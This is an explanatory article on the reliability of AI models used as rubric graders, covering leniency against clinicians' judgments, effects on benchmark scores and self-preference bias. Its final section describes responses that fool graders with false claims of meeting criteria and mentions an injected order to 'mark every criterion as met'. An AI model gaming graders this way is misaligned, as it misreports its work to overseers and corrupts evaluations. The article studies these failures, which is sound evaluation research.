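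GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error categories was nearly the same for both graders. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures reflect basic limits of rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. That may be right, but both graders used the same rubrics, which could also explain the similarity. In a sample of those rubrics, about half the weight belonged to criteria that require a specific assertion, and these give any grader many chances to credit a response that only comes close to making it.

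The classification method could also make the two graders look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 classified every case after voting, as a panel member, to reject all of them. It was told that the grader had been fooled, and it was given the criterion and the graders' explanations but not the response. A doctor might well agree with the weaker grader on some of these cases, such as the X-ray advice above, because a patient who follows it gets the right care whether or not the word "fracture" appears.

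### Four graders and two clinicians

Human verdicts give a better test of leniency, if the humans agree on the standard. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. The same four models then graded the 200 replies on a single criterion, which required a reply to acknowledge that important information was missing, express appropriate uncertainty or ask a clarifying question, instead of answering confidently as if nothing were missing.

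Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies against the same criterion, without knowing which model had written each reply or what the graders had decided. One clinician accepted 26 and the other 35. The table shows the number of errors each grader made when measured against each clinician's judgments.

| Grader | Replies accepted, of 50 | Stricter clinician: false positives | Stricter clinician: false negatives | More lenient clinician: false positives | More lenient clinician: false negatives |
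|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

All four graders were too lenient far more often than too strict when compared with the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of the 24 replies that this clinician rejected. The imbalance was smaller when the graders were compared with the more lenient clinician, and Grok 4.3 was too strict more often than too lenient. Once the analysis allowed for the small sample, only GPT-5.5 accepted clearly more replies than the lenient clinician did.

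The graders were also lenient on some of the same replies. All four accepted 31 of the replies, of which the stricter clinician rejected 8 and the more lenient clinician rejected 5. A clinician may therefore still reject a reply that every grader accepts.

The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 replies (a kappa of 0.47). Afrasyab suggests that this may reflect a real difference of policy. One doctor may want a model to ask questions before it advises, and another may prefer conditional safety advice and an admission of uncertainty. In one conversation, the user's message broke off partway through a question about a single line of cocaine. Gemini 3.5 Flash noted the break, guessed the rest of the question and gave a firm answer. GPT-5.5 rejected this reply, though Afrasyab notes that a clinician might have accepted it. It is unclear whether the reply meets the criterion, because it acknowledges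 the gap but answers as if there were none.

Cutting messages automatically also created some odd test items. The 50 replies answered 33 different prompts, and Afrasyab judged that 14 of these were still answerable after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which expressing uncertainty may not be appropriate. But these items don't seem to explain the leniency, because the gap between graders and humans widened from 21 to 29 percentage points on the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with the two clinicians, because Afrasyab alone decided which prompts were valid and was also a third rater in the human majority.

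### Graders stricter than people

Other studies have found the opposite. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts read one plan the model wrote before this training and one it wrote after, and decided which of ten criteria each plan met. The researchers compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

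The graders agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts decided that a plan failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts decided that it met one. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader failed a plan on a criterion that the experts said it met.

The grading rules explain much of this strictness. For each criterion, a grader had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, and a single violation was enough to fail the criterion. The guidelines cover problems that include vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and needless cost. If a plan had an 85% chance of passing each guideline independently, it would pass all seven only 32% of the time. The experts generally accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. An expert could therefore pass a plan for including a control experiment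 while a grader failed it for leaving out the details, and neither would have misread the plan. Goel and colleagues also suggest that the gap comes from different readings of partial fulfilment.

A grader's instructions affect how lenient it is. Models small enough to run locally were often too lenient when they graded the criteria directly, so the researchers told their training grader, a version of Qwen3-30B, to list a plan's weaknesses first. This made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, a model from the same family as the training grader graded without that step and accepted about half of the unmet criteria. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

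The other strict result comes from *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, April 2026), a study of Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o graded its own answers to questions that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency. It had no rubric, but compared each answer with the agency's official reply and gave a single verdict of correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers rated the same answers using the official reply and the relevant law. They were not legal experts, but they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

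GPT-4o wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers, or about 3% of the incorrect ones, and wrongly failed 10.8%, or 15% of the correct ones. Chae and colleagues found that it often failed correct answers for containing more detail than a short official reply, and could also fail accurate answers that were less specific than the reply. The few incorrect answers it passed included generic ones that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible. Comparing against an official answer seems to have kept GPT-4o from passing most incorrect answers, but also made it too strict about matching that answer's level of detail.

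### The grader, the wording or the human reference

How lenient a grader appears depends on how strict the human reference is. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5's false positives fell from 17 to 9 when a different clinician supplied the reference judgments, with the same graders, criterion and replies. Anyone who reports that a grader is lenient therefore needs to specify whose standard they used.

Graders also differ in leniency when they grade the same work by the same criteria. On one set of research plans, written by the model before training, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 35.6% of the criteria and GPT-5-Thinking passed 18.1%. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, using one rubric and a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model's average mark was 219 points higher than the harshest model's, although all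 12 models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56).

Severity can also change between versions of a model. Sunkavalli compared older and newer models from the same provider in five pairs and found a shift in every pair, by as much as 133 points. These were marks on a scale, so the sizes of the shifts don't translate into error rates for met-or-not-met verdicts. The shifts are still a reason to test a grader again after an upgrade, even to a better model.

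The wording of a rubric has a less predictable effect. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the models stayed in nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For a set of English essays, the correlation was only 0.56, so the wording there partly determined which models were harsh.

The share of criteria that responses meet also affects how many false positives and false negatives a grader makes, regardless of anyone's standards. A grader can make a false positive only on a criterion that the reference marks as unmet, so if responses meet most criteria, even a rather lenient grader may make more false negatives than false positives. Calculating the false positive rate over unmet criteria and the false negative rate over met criteria removes this effect.

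| Grader and reference | Share the reference accepts | Unmet criteria that the grader accepts | Met criteria that the grader rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, stricter clinician | 52% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, more lenient clinician | 70% | 60% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3, stricter clinician | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3, more lenient clinician | 70% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety answers | 72% | 3% | 15% |
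| GPT-5-Thinking, research plans before training | 78% | 2% | 78% |

Grok 4.3 passed 5 of the 15 replies that the more lenient clinician rejected (a third) and failed 7 of the 35 that this clinician accepted (a fifth). It was therefore still more likely to err on a reply that should fail, even though having more false negatives than false positives made it look slightly strict. With only 15 rejected replies, the one-third rate could easily be off by 20 points or more.

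GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking remain strict by either measure. The most plausible reason is the task each was given. GPT-5-Thinking had to search each plan for violations, and GPT-4o had to check each answer against an official one. In Afrasyab's study, by contrast, a grader could accept a reply after finding any one of three things in it, and most of the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics are about whether some piece of content is present. A model that looks for either faults or evidence in favour of a response will probably find some.

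This account fits the four studies, but none of them tested it by giving the same grader both kinds of instruction and comparing the results with the same human verdicts. It also doesn't explain the strict graders in the Japanese study, which judged ordinary medical criteria with no list of violations to fill in. Newer models may have become harsher, or the graders may only look strict because the physicians in that study were generous.

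### What leniency does to a model's score

A grader's error rates determine how a model's true pass rate, the share of criteria that its responses really meet, turns into the pass rate that a benchmark reports. If all criteria have equal positive weights, then

observed pass rate = true positive rate × true pass rate + false positive rate × (1 − true pass rate)

Suppose a hypothetical grader credits 97% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones. A model that truly meets 40% of the criteria scores 0.97 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 56.8%. A model that meets 60% scores 0.97 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 70.2%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13.4.

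The weaker model gains 16.8 points and the stronger one gains 10.2, because the weaker model has more unmet criteria for the grader to credit by mistake. Any gap between two models' true pass rates is multiplied by the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.67 here. At a true pass rate of about 91%, the criteria wrongly credited and those wrongly rejected cancel out. Above that rate, this lenient grader lowers scores, and a model that meets every criterion gets 97%.

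A grader can also shrink gaps between scores without inflating the scores much. If responses met 30% of the medical criteria, as guessed earlier, GPT-4o-mini's true positive rate is about 77% and its false positive rate about 15%. It raised the overall pass rate by only 3.5 points, but at these rates it would reduce a 20-point gap to about 12.5 points. A developer who checked only whether the average score looked right would miss most of this distortion. GPT-OSS-120B would reduce the same gap to about 16.5 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 9.

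Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. With the hypothetical grader, telling the 40% model from the 60% model takes about twice as many verdicts as with a perfect grader, if the verdicts are independent.

If the error rates are the same for every model, leniency leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the grader accepts met criteria more often than unmet ones. Leniency still matters when a decision depends on the score itself. If a hospital required a model to meet 65% of the criteria, the model that meets 60% would pass with a score of 70.2%.

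A grader can rank models in the wrong order if its error rate differs between them. Suppose model A truly meets 50% of the criteria and model B meets 45%. With the hypothetical grader, A scores 63.5% and B scores 60.2%. If the grader accepts 37% of B's unmet criteria instead of 30%, B scores 64.0% and moves ahead. The classification of wrong credits suggests that this could happen without bias towards a particular developer, because a model that touches on every topic without quite making the required point gives the grader more near misses to accept than a model that omits the topic.

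Afrasyab's results include a small reversal of this kind. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, it found overconfident answers in 14% of its own replies and 16% of Grok 4.3's, which ranked GPT-5.5 second among the four models. Averaged across all four graders, the rates were 26% for GPT-5.5 and 23% for Grok 4.3, which ranked GPT-5.5 third. The gaps between the two models amount to one or two replies out of 50. Across the four providers, graders were somewhat more generous to their own provider's model even after Afrasyab allowed for each grader's general leniency, but the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant.

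A grader's error rates can differ between sets of responses without the grader being at fault. In the research-plan study, GPT-5-Thinking accepted 22% of the criteria that experts passed in plans written before training and 29% in plans written after it. The experts' own pass rate rose from about 78% to 84%. If GPT-5-Thinking's error rates had stayed the same, its pass rate would have risen by little more than one point. With its actual error rates, the rise is nearly eight points. Training may have taught the model that wrote the plans to appeal to graders. Alternatively, the later plans may have met the criteria more fully, which would not have changed the experts' verdicts because the experts had already accepted the partial versions.

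## Why graders favour outputs from their own model family

A grader may be more lenient with some models than with others. In Afrasyab's medical study, graders were somewhat more generous to their own provider's model. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to overrate outputs from itself or its model family more than it overrates other models' outputs. A family here means models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Benchmarks often test the grader itself or another model from its family.

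A grader that scores its own work highly may be showing self-preference, but it may also be lenient with everyone, or its work may really be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined the last possibility with maths, knowledge and coding questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven graders compared their own responses with those of seven other models. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, about 97% of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself went to a correct answer, so most of its preference was deserved. Its own answer was seldom the wrong one, but when it was, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

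A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make it again while judging, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The graders voted for the replacement nearly as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, though only 20 problems were available for this test.

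### A ratio for criterion-by-criterion grading

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended Chen and colleagues' measure to rubrics in April 2026. They start with the criteria that a response truly fails and count how often the grader accepts them anyway:

self-preference ratio = (false positive rate on the grader's own outputs) ÷ (mean false positive rate on unrelated models' outputs)

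If a grader wrongly accepts 30% of the criteria that its own responses fail and 20% of those that unrelated models' responses fail, the ratio is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A grader that makes this error equally often for all models gets a ratio of 1, even if it is lenient or its own responses are better. The denominator excludes other models from the grader's family, because a bias towards them would hide its bias towards itself.

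Twelve models both wrote and graded outputs: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen3, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The benchmarks were IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and Pombal and colleagues turned each hidden test of the code into a criterion, which gave 5,685 tests for 177 problems. The grader had to decide whether a program would pass a test, and they ran the program to get the reference label. A program can't label HealthBench outputs, so they used the majority vote of five graders, one from each family, as the reference. When a grader overlooks a fault described by one of HealthBench's negative criteria, that counts as a false positive.

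The table shows the rates behind some of the ratios, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Grader | Own failed criteria accepted | Unrelated models' failed criteria accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
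| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| IFEval | GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) |
| IFEval | Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) |
| IFEval | Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) |
| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) |
| HealthBench | Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 (1.14 to 1.17) |
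| HealthBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) |
| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only those of Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. GPT-5's own responses failed only 32 IFEval criteria, and it wrongly marked seven of those as met, which is too small a sample to conclude much. On HealthBench, six graders favoured themselves, while four, including both Llama models and Claude Haiku 4.5, were stricter with their own responses than with other models'.

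### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench, at 97%. Its ratio is so high largely because it almost never accepted unrelated models' failures. By contrast, Gemma 3 27B, a lenient grader, accepted 87.6% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.14 even if it had accepted all of its own failures.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how much a score changes. GPT-5's programs failed only about 6% of the tests. If GPT-5 had graded those failures as it graded unrelated models' failures, its measured pass rate would have dropped by about 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.34, but it failed far more tests, and the same calculation lowers its pass rate by about 7 points. For a leaderboard, the change in score matters as well as the ratio.

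A low ratio isn't a sign of a good grader either. Qwen3-235B had the lowest ratio on LiveCodeBench, but its overall accuracy of 65% implies that it wrongly marked as failed nearly half of the tests that the programs passed.

The confidence intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual verdicts as if they were independent. GPT-5's 337 failed tests come from at most 177 programs, and probably far fewer, since one bug can make a program fail many tests. If GPT-5 missed a bug when grading one test, it may have missed it on every test for that program.

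### Harder mistakes, or a preference?

A strong model's bugs may be harder to find. GPT-5's program, for example, might fail only on an unusual input instead of crashing at once, as a weak model's might. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped responses by the twelve graders' average accuracy on them, then recalculated the ratios within each group.

| Average accuracy of the twelve graders | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
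|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% (hardest of these groups) | 13.74 | 1.13 | 1.86 |
| 60–70% | 14.66 | 1.98 | 1.33 |
| 70–80% | 7.36 | 3.98 | 2.06 |
| 80–90% | 0.00 | 7.35 | 2.76 |

GPT-5's ratio stayed high in three of the four difficulty groups, and in the easiest it made no errors in its own favour. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell almost to 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty could explain its errors there, but not in the easier groups. However, its ratio was 8.36 in a still harder set of only 29 responses, so difficulty doesn't explain all its errors on hard responses either. The twelve graders' average accuracy is only a rough guide to which bugs would fool a strong grader, because most of them are much weaker than GPT-5.

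A closer comparison uses only tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program failed. On these tests, GPT-5 was about 5 times as likely to accept its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as likely as GPT-OSS-120B's and 12 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. The intervals are wide, but their lower ends are all above 3. This comparison resembles the control Roytburg and colleagues used, and it rules out test difficulty as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out a difference in the bugs, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

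Results for the two OpenAI models suggest that the bugs do matter. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted at least 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 20% of its own. A grader that mainly favoured text it had written itself would do the reverse. GPT-5, in turn, wrongly accepted about 7% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures, well above its 1.9% for unrelated models but far below its 38% for itself. (The paper's family ratio for GPT-5, 11.91, implies a higher figure than 7%, but it appears to average in GPT-5's verdicts on its own work.)

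GPT-5's ratio most likely results from a combination of subtle bugs, ways of reasoning that both OpenAI models share, and some further tendency to accept its own code. These data don't show how much each contributes.

### The effect on HealthBench scores

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each grader's score for each model exceeded the reference panel's score, after subtracting the grader's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

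Subtracting a grader's average leniency doesn't remove all of leniency's effects, because a lenient grader raises weak models' scores the most. Gemma 3 4B is one of the weaker models, and six other graders gave it bonuses of 3 to 5 points, so perhaps a third of its 10.9-point bonus has nothing to do with self-preference. The same effect explains why Llama 4 Scout gave itself a bonus of 2.6 points although its ratio was only 0.80. Five other graders gave Scout even larger bonuses. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself no bonus.

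Leniency doesn't explain GPT-5's bonus, because GPT-5 had the highest reference score and a lenient grader would tend to narrow its lead. But the two Claude graders also gave it 1 to 2 extra points, so the reference panel may have wrongly withheld some of the 4.6 points.

The panel is a weak point in the design because its members (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were also among the graders under test, so errors in a member's own favour could pass into the reference labels. To check this, the researchers rebuilt the panel for each grader without models from that grader's family. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the other ten graders' ratios barely changed. The original design therefore hid a bias in GPT-OSS-120B and understated the one in GPT-5.

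Removing a model family doesn't make the remaining graders accurate. The four panel members for which the paper gives figures scored 0.61 to 0.68 against HealthBench's physicians, lower than the 0.709 that GPT-4.1 scored in 2025. If GPT-5 correctly credited valid content in its own answers that weaker graders missed, those verdicts would count as self-preference.

The ratios also depend on which models each grader is compared with. When the researchers compared each grader only with models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell to 1.38, Qwen3-235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. GPT-5's self-preference on HealthBench persisted in every check of this kind, but the evidence for the smaller deviations from 1, in either direction, is much weaker.

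### Recognition, length and familiar wording

The best-known explanation is that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries.

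Training the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, left them on the same trend line, which made it less likely that training itself caused the effect. Panickssery and colleagues did not regard the correlation as proof that recognition causes self-preference. Their measurements also did not control well for quality. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 supplying the reference judgments, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. The retest covered only 59 summaries from one news source and 104 from another, but it makes the original 2024 study weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased at all.

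Pombal and colleagues looked for the same link in rubric grading by asking nine open models whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a grader's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and uncertain on IFEval. This fits the recognition explanation, but a grader might also be more inclined to claim a program as its own when the program looks correct, in which case the code's apparent quality would cause both its claim of authorship and its grade.

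Length also mattered on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own programs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no trend. Long programs give a grader more code to check, so the LiveCodeBench result may reflect the difficulty of grading them as much as any self-preference.

A third theory is that graders favour familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. If familiarity were the whole cause, a grader would treat its own text and other models' text alike when their perplexity was similar. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. The graders' own outputs rarely had high perplexity, so the other quarters contain too few of them for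 a useful comparison.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without using any text written by the models. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, and the ten then rated the choices. The choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. Yet after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same score, they found no self-preference on average. This suggests that the bias depends on how a model writes, though individual graders varied a lot and choosing ingredients is very different from answering a medical question.

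In that study, graders rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on average, on a 7-point scale, when the prompt described it as their own than when it credited another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten graders showed this difference. A benchmark should therefore never tell a grader that it wrote a response. But hiding authorship isn't enough, since the graders in Pombal and colleagues' tests favoured their own outputs without being told who had written what.

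### Side-by-side judging

Grading against criteria does seem to limit self-preference relative to comparing two responses. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues gave the nine open models the same criteria and had them grade by four methods: one criterion per call, the whole rubric in one call, a single overall score, and a comparison of two responses. Self-preference was much stronger in comparisons than with the other methods, perhaps because seeing two responses together makes it easier to recognise one's own. Criterion grading had no clear advantage over a single overall score, and separate calls led to slightly more self-preference than whole-rubric calls.

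In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers side by side, scoring them on five qualities and ranking them, without being told which model wrote which. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders ranked that same answer. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B.

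Those figures depend on how much room an answer has to rise. Other graders already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could move them up by only about one place. It nearly always did, so its bias may be no weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The bias did not always show in the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less on a 5-point scale than other graders did, apparently because it scored harshly in general, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

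Removing the rubric made almost no difference (1.26 places), and telling the graders the name of the model that wrote each output reduced the bias slightly. The second result seems to conflict with the effect of labels in the story experiment, but a model may not connect a product name with itself as readily as it understands "your own". Ansari and colleagues had no physicians' rankings for comparison, so they cannot tell whether a grader that disagreed with the other seven was wrong.

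### The criteria most affected

Pombal and colleagues used about 212,000 verdicts on 400 conversations to estimate which HealthBench criteria made self-preference worse. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of a false positive on a grader's own response, beyond its effect on other models' responses.

| Feature of the criterion | Multiplier of the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
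| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referral theme | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health theme | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex response theme | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Communication has the largest estimated effect, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be trivial or enormous. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it tests, such as accuracy or communication quality. Those labels made no clear difference, so the results don't show that graders favour their own outputs more on tone than on accuracy. The result for emergency referrals is more worrying in practice, because a missed instruction to seek urgent care can matter more than anything else in a response.

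Negative criteria had a small but fairly certain effect on self-preference. A grader was slightly more likely to overlook a fault in its own response than you would expect from the general difficulty of negative criteria.

### Bias between families against human labels

The HealthBench figures are based on a panel of models. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison with human experts. People with doctorates, business degrees or similar experience wrote rubrics for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, then judged reports by o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 against each criterion. In a check, other experts agreed closely with their judgements (kappa 0.91).

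For each grader and each author, the researchers subtracted the share of criteria that the experts accepted from the share that the grader accepted. The table gives these differences in percentage points for graders from 2025. A grader's bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest of its three differences.

| Grader | o3's reports | DeepSeek-R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Bias index |
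|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium reasoning | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed reasoning | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Of the three models that graded their own reports, only o3 was most lenient toward itself, by about 2 points over its average for the other two. Grok 4 was more lenient toward DeepSeek-R1 than toward itself, and DeepSeek-R1 was less lenient toward its own reports than toward Grok 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote none of the reports, yet its leniency varied more across the three models than that of any other grader in the table. A grader can therefore distort a ranking by several points without any self-preference, so choosing one from an uninvolved family doesn't guarantee fairness.

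Wang and colleagues selected GPT-OSS-120B for their benchmark and had it reason more on some kinds of criteria than on others. They chose this mixture after seeing the results, so its index of 0.5 may make it look slightly better than it is.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects once they controlled for the grader's general errors. On ProfBench, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from low to high moved its error on o3's reports from −1.0 to +1.6 points but hardly changed its error on DeepSeek-R1's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at high effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. Reasoning probably helped it catch other models' failures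 more than its own.

### A five-family panel and fewer disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues also tested majority voting by a panel of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each member, the table shows its own ratio on LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio for its outputs, and the share of tests its programs passed.

| Member | Tests passed | Member's own ratio | Panel's ratio for its outputs |
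|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage but was still four times as likely to accept GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so each of these errors needed votes from at least two graders from other families. The panel's ratios roughly follow the quality of the code, which suggests that much of the remaining advantage arose because strong models' bugs are harder to find. Whatever the cause, the panel favoured the strongest author, and its ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 mean that it was less likely to accept weaker models' failures.

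On IFEval, the panel lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen3-235B's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to including accurate graders. Their analysis doesn't support this, because it relates a panel's make-up to the ratios of its individual members instead of the ratio of the panel as a whole, and more accurate members tended to have higher ratios.

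Using several graders instead of one sometimes makes little difference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared grading by its panel of leading models with grading by each member alone. The tested models' relative results changed little compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most also reduced self-preference on IFEval. Disagreement is a useful warning because detecting it doesn't require reference labels. But disputed criteria are often the difficult ones, and a medical benchmark that discarded them might lose the requirements that distinguish safe answers from those that only look safe. Sending those criteria to a human expert would keep them in the test.

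## How graders accept a response's claim that it meets the criteria

A response's false claim about its own contents can also mislead a grader. Suppose a criterion is "derives the formula for the period of a pendulum". The response gives the formula and adds that a full derivation appears above, with every step justified, but there is no derivation. A grader that returns "met" has accepted the claim that there is a derivation as evidence that there is one.

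A compliance claim is a response's statement that it meets the criteria. In the cases of wrongly given credit that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the response usually came close to the required content, but a response that relies on compliance claims may contain none of it. Graders probably accept these claims because they use the criterion's own vocabulary, so a text that mentions a derivation looks, on a quick reading, much like a text that contains one.

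A compliance claim is a statement that the response meets the criteria, whereas an injected instruction is an order to the grader, such as "mark every criterion as met". A rule against obeying orders therefore doesn't cover claims. A grader also can't treat every claim as an attack, because a claim can be true and made for a good reason, as when a copywriter delivers a text with the note "198 words, as requested". *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, uses a grading prompt with separate rules for claims and instructions. The grader must judge the actual answer instead of claims of compliance, and treat any instructions in the answer as content to evaluate.

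Graders make this error when judging actions as well as written answers. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 graders on recordings of AI agents operating computers. They found that the graders relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, and that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

### A model that learned to claim derivations

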